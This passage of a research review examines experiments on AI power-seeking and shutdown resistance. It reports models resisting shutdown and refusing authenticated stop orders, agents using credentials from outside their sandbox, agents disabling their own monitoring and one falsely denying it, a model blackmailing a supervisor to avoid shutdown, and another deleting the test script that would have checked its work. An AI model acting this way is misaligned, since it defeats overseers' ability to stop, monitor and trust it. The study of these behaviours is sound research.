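Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models, also acted as the judge, and it flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of the 51. After correction, the rates ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models' rates between 0.28% and 1.54%. The judge also flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers had told a model to seek power, so it could recognise the behaviour. But the reviewers checked only some of the 2,749 unflagged tasks, and the researchers had told the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator commands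 where this was normal practice. The true rates could therefore be somewhat higher.

If these models had a strong drive to survive, they should have sought power more often when threatened with termination. Before correction, the judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks (1.00%) under the threat alone, compared with 14 of 700 (2.00%) at baseline. The difference is too small to show that threats reduce power-seeking, but there is no sign that they increase it.

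One model did respond to the threat in a way that looks like means-ends reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept checking its pass rate, and when the rate fell to 69%, the model wrote that it would go back and fix earlier tasks to get above 70%. It did this openly, and more often when the researchers had included the threat. Nobody had asked it to return to those tasks, but improving its work is probably among the least worrying ways for a model to avoid being switched off.

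The judge flagged longer tasks more often: 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Models may seek more access when a task is difficult, although a longer task also gives them more chances to take unnecessary actions. Within individual models, the link between task length and flagging was clear only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2.

Gemini scored high partly because it could see the names of all ten tasks from the start. It often finished one task and began the next without waiting for instructions, guessing them from the task's name. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to misunderstanding rather than strategy. Grok 4 Fast had a perfect record, but it seldom reached the stage where other models misbehaved. It usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition.

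### Orders to stop

Resistance to shutdown has attracted more attention than gathering access, because the theorems on shutdown suggest that a great many goals give an agent a reason to avoid it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, recounts the best-known experiments, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues began reporting in 2025. They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems, and the models ran a command to request each one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

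The models had also been told to finish a set of problems, which conflicted with allowing shutdown. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the instruction said to comply even if shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

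Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that the models were confused about what to do. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models the reason for the shutdown, which was that the developers intended to wipe them and install a more capable system. This second result is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive, because that reason would have given a model with such a wish more cause to resist.

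Ambiguity less easily explains why Grok 4 resisted two times in three after a fairly plain instruction. But Thorstad points out that most of the resistance came from this one model, that nothing harmful was at stake, and that the study used a single task. Thorstad also compares such agents to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a model may keep working by default and still stop when someone clearly tells it to.

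In a later, related test in SysAdmin, the researchers sent the model a security alert during a run, ordering it to abandon its task. The alert included a code that the original instructions had told the model to expect. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Grok 4 also refused fairly often, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never did. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately from power-seeking.

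The models' stated reasons concerned the source of the order. Opus argued that an attacker must have stolen the code because the alert came as a user message, not a system message, but the researchers could not send Claude models system messages mid-conversation. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message, which did not exist in this set-up, and Grok 4 called the alert an attempt to trick it. Grok 4 refused about twice as often when it was also threatened with termination.

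Distrust of unusual orders is reasonable in an administrator, since real attackers do impersonate managers. But an agent that wanted to carry on would give the same reason as an excuse. The experiment doesn't show whether the refusals were caution or resistance, because it never gave a model an order from a source that the model accepted as genuine. Opus's refusals would look like caution if it obeyed such an order every time, and more like resistance if it found some other objection.

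### What training does to written answers

Another kind of test has models describe what they would do. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written scenarios covering six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share people's aims, and deception in general. The tested model writes a response to each scenario, and another model scores the response from 0 to 1 for signs of the behaviour. A score of 0.5 or more counts as positive.

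In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. It is asked how it would handle them and invited to include steps that people might not notice. In another, the model manages a project in which a team member has fallen ill, and it must report to a boss who cares only about results and may replace the model. These prompts nearly suggest the answer, so the benchmark measures how readily a model writes about such plans when the opportunity is obvious, not how often it would act on one.

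*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model's developers released copies from many stages, so the researchers could test each copy on the same 76 scenarios. The model first learned from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

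| Stage of training | Positive responses out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate fell to less than half its starting value, whereas it should have kept rising if reinforcement learning made models steadily more inclined to seek power. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested that model only at the start and end. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that solving a math problem correctly gives a model little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. They add that the final model might still have the same tendencies but express them less often.

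The scoring is a weak point. GPT-4o was the main judge, and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same responses. They agreed on 68.75% on average, but Gemini seems to have flagged almost nothing. At the first stage, GPT-4o flagged 19 of the 76 responses and the two judges agreed on 57. At the last, GPT-4o flagged 9 and they agreed on 67. In both cases, the agreement is exactly what it would be if Gemini had flagged none, and the same is true at more than half of the stages. If so, agreement was higher at the end only because GPT-4o flagged fewer responses, and the whole rise and fall in flagged responses depends on one judge's standards. Human scores for even a few dozen responses from each stage would help a great deal.

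### Access left within reach

Developers have begun to report whether agents use available access that they were not given. In November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). The older Mythos 5, the model behind most of the incidents in the UK institute's security test, did so in 39%.

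The newer model is at least as capable but took such access far less often, so the tendency does not necessarily follow from ability. However, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An agent that escapes monitoring has more freedom to act, so whatever the cause, the result resembles a convergent means.

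### Four explanations

The agent may have worked out that access, or staying switched on, would help it finish its task. Omohundro and Bostrom describe this process, *means-ends reasoning*, in their arguments. The best sign of it is Opus 4.6 returning to old tasks at 69%, because the action fitted the threat so closely. The shutdown experiments also fit this explanation if the models were protecting the task and not themselves. In that case, most had no reason left to resist once stopping became part of the instructions. However, a model's written reasons need not be what caused its behaviour, and none of these experiments made the means useless to test whether the model would stop pursuing them.

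Models may instead be imitating text. Their training data includes many stories in which a machine resists being shut down, and some tests resemble the start of such a story. Thorstad recounts an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 found emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Someone who read those two facts in a novel would expect blackmail. InstrumentalEval's scenarios are also weakened by their resemblance to fiction. However, threats of termination are just as familiar from fiction, and in SysAdmin such a threat did not raise the rate of power-seeking. The agents in Crafter were not trained on text, so imitation can't explain why they made tools and shelters, but their reward favoured doing so.

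Habits from training are a third possible explanation. A model that has been rewarded for finishing thousands of tasks may keep working past obstacles even when this achieves nothing, just as Arghal and colleagues' agent sometimes picked up a key when there was no door to open. After struggling for 15 turns to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that would have tested its work. Large changes between versions of a model, such as from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, also suggest that training strongly affects the tendency. But training can also change a model's reasoning or its understanding of the rules, so these differences don't show that habits are the cause.

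Finally, the agent may misread the task. This explains much of Gemini's score in SysAdmin, most of the shutdown resistance in models other than Grok 4, and perhaps the refusals of the security alert. It does not explain the UK institute's results well, because those models still attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm.

On present evidence, misreading explains more of the striking numbers than the other three explanations do, and habit plausibly explains much of the rest. Means-ends reasoning probably plays some role, since language models can plan over many steps, but no experiment has yet shown that it is why they take extra access or resist shutdown.

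### One password, four changes

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving an agent one forbidden shortcut and varying the test. Suppose a model has to repair a website, and one of the files it must read contains an administrator's password. Using the password would make the repair much quicker, but the instructions forbid it. The researchers first measure how often the model uses the password anyway, then make one change at a time.

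| Change | If the behaviour drops sharply, the likely cause was |
|---|---|
| The password no longer helps with the repair, and the model can see this | Means-ends reasoning |
| The model has to state the rule correctly before it starts | Misreading the task |
| Invented, dull terms replace anything that sounds like hacking or a story about AI | Imitation of text |
| The researchers use a copy of the model from before its training on finishing tasks | Habit from training |

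The last comparison needs a check that the earlier copy can do the repair and use the password, since otherwise a drop might only reflect a lack of ability. The causes could also combine. A model might habitually look for passwords but use one only after reasoning that it would help, in which case both changes would reduce the rate.

The temptation has to be strong enough that the model gives in fairly often, because a drop from a low rate takes many runs to detect. If a model used the password 2% of the time, the researchers would need about 2,300 runs in each condition for a good chance of detecting a fall to 1%, more than three times as many as SysAdmin had. At a starting rate of 39%, the rate for Mythos 5 in the weakened sandbox, about 30 runs per condition would be enough to detect a fall to 10%.
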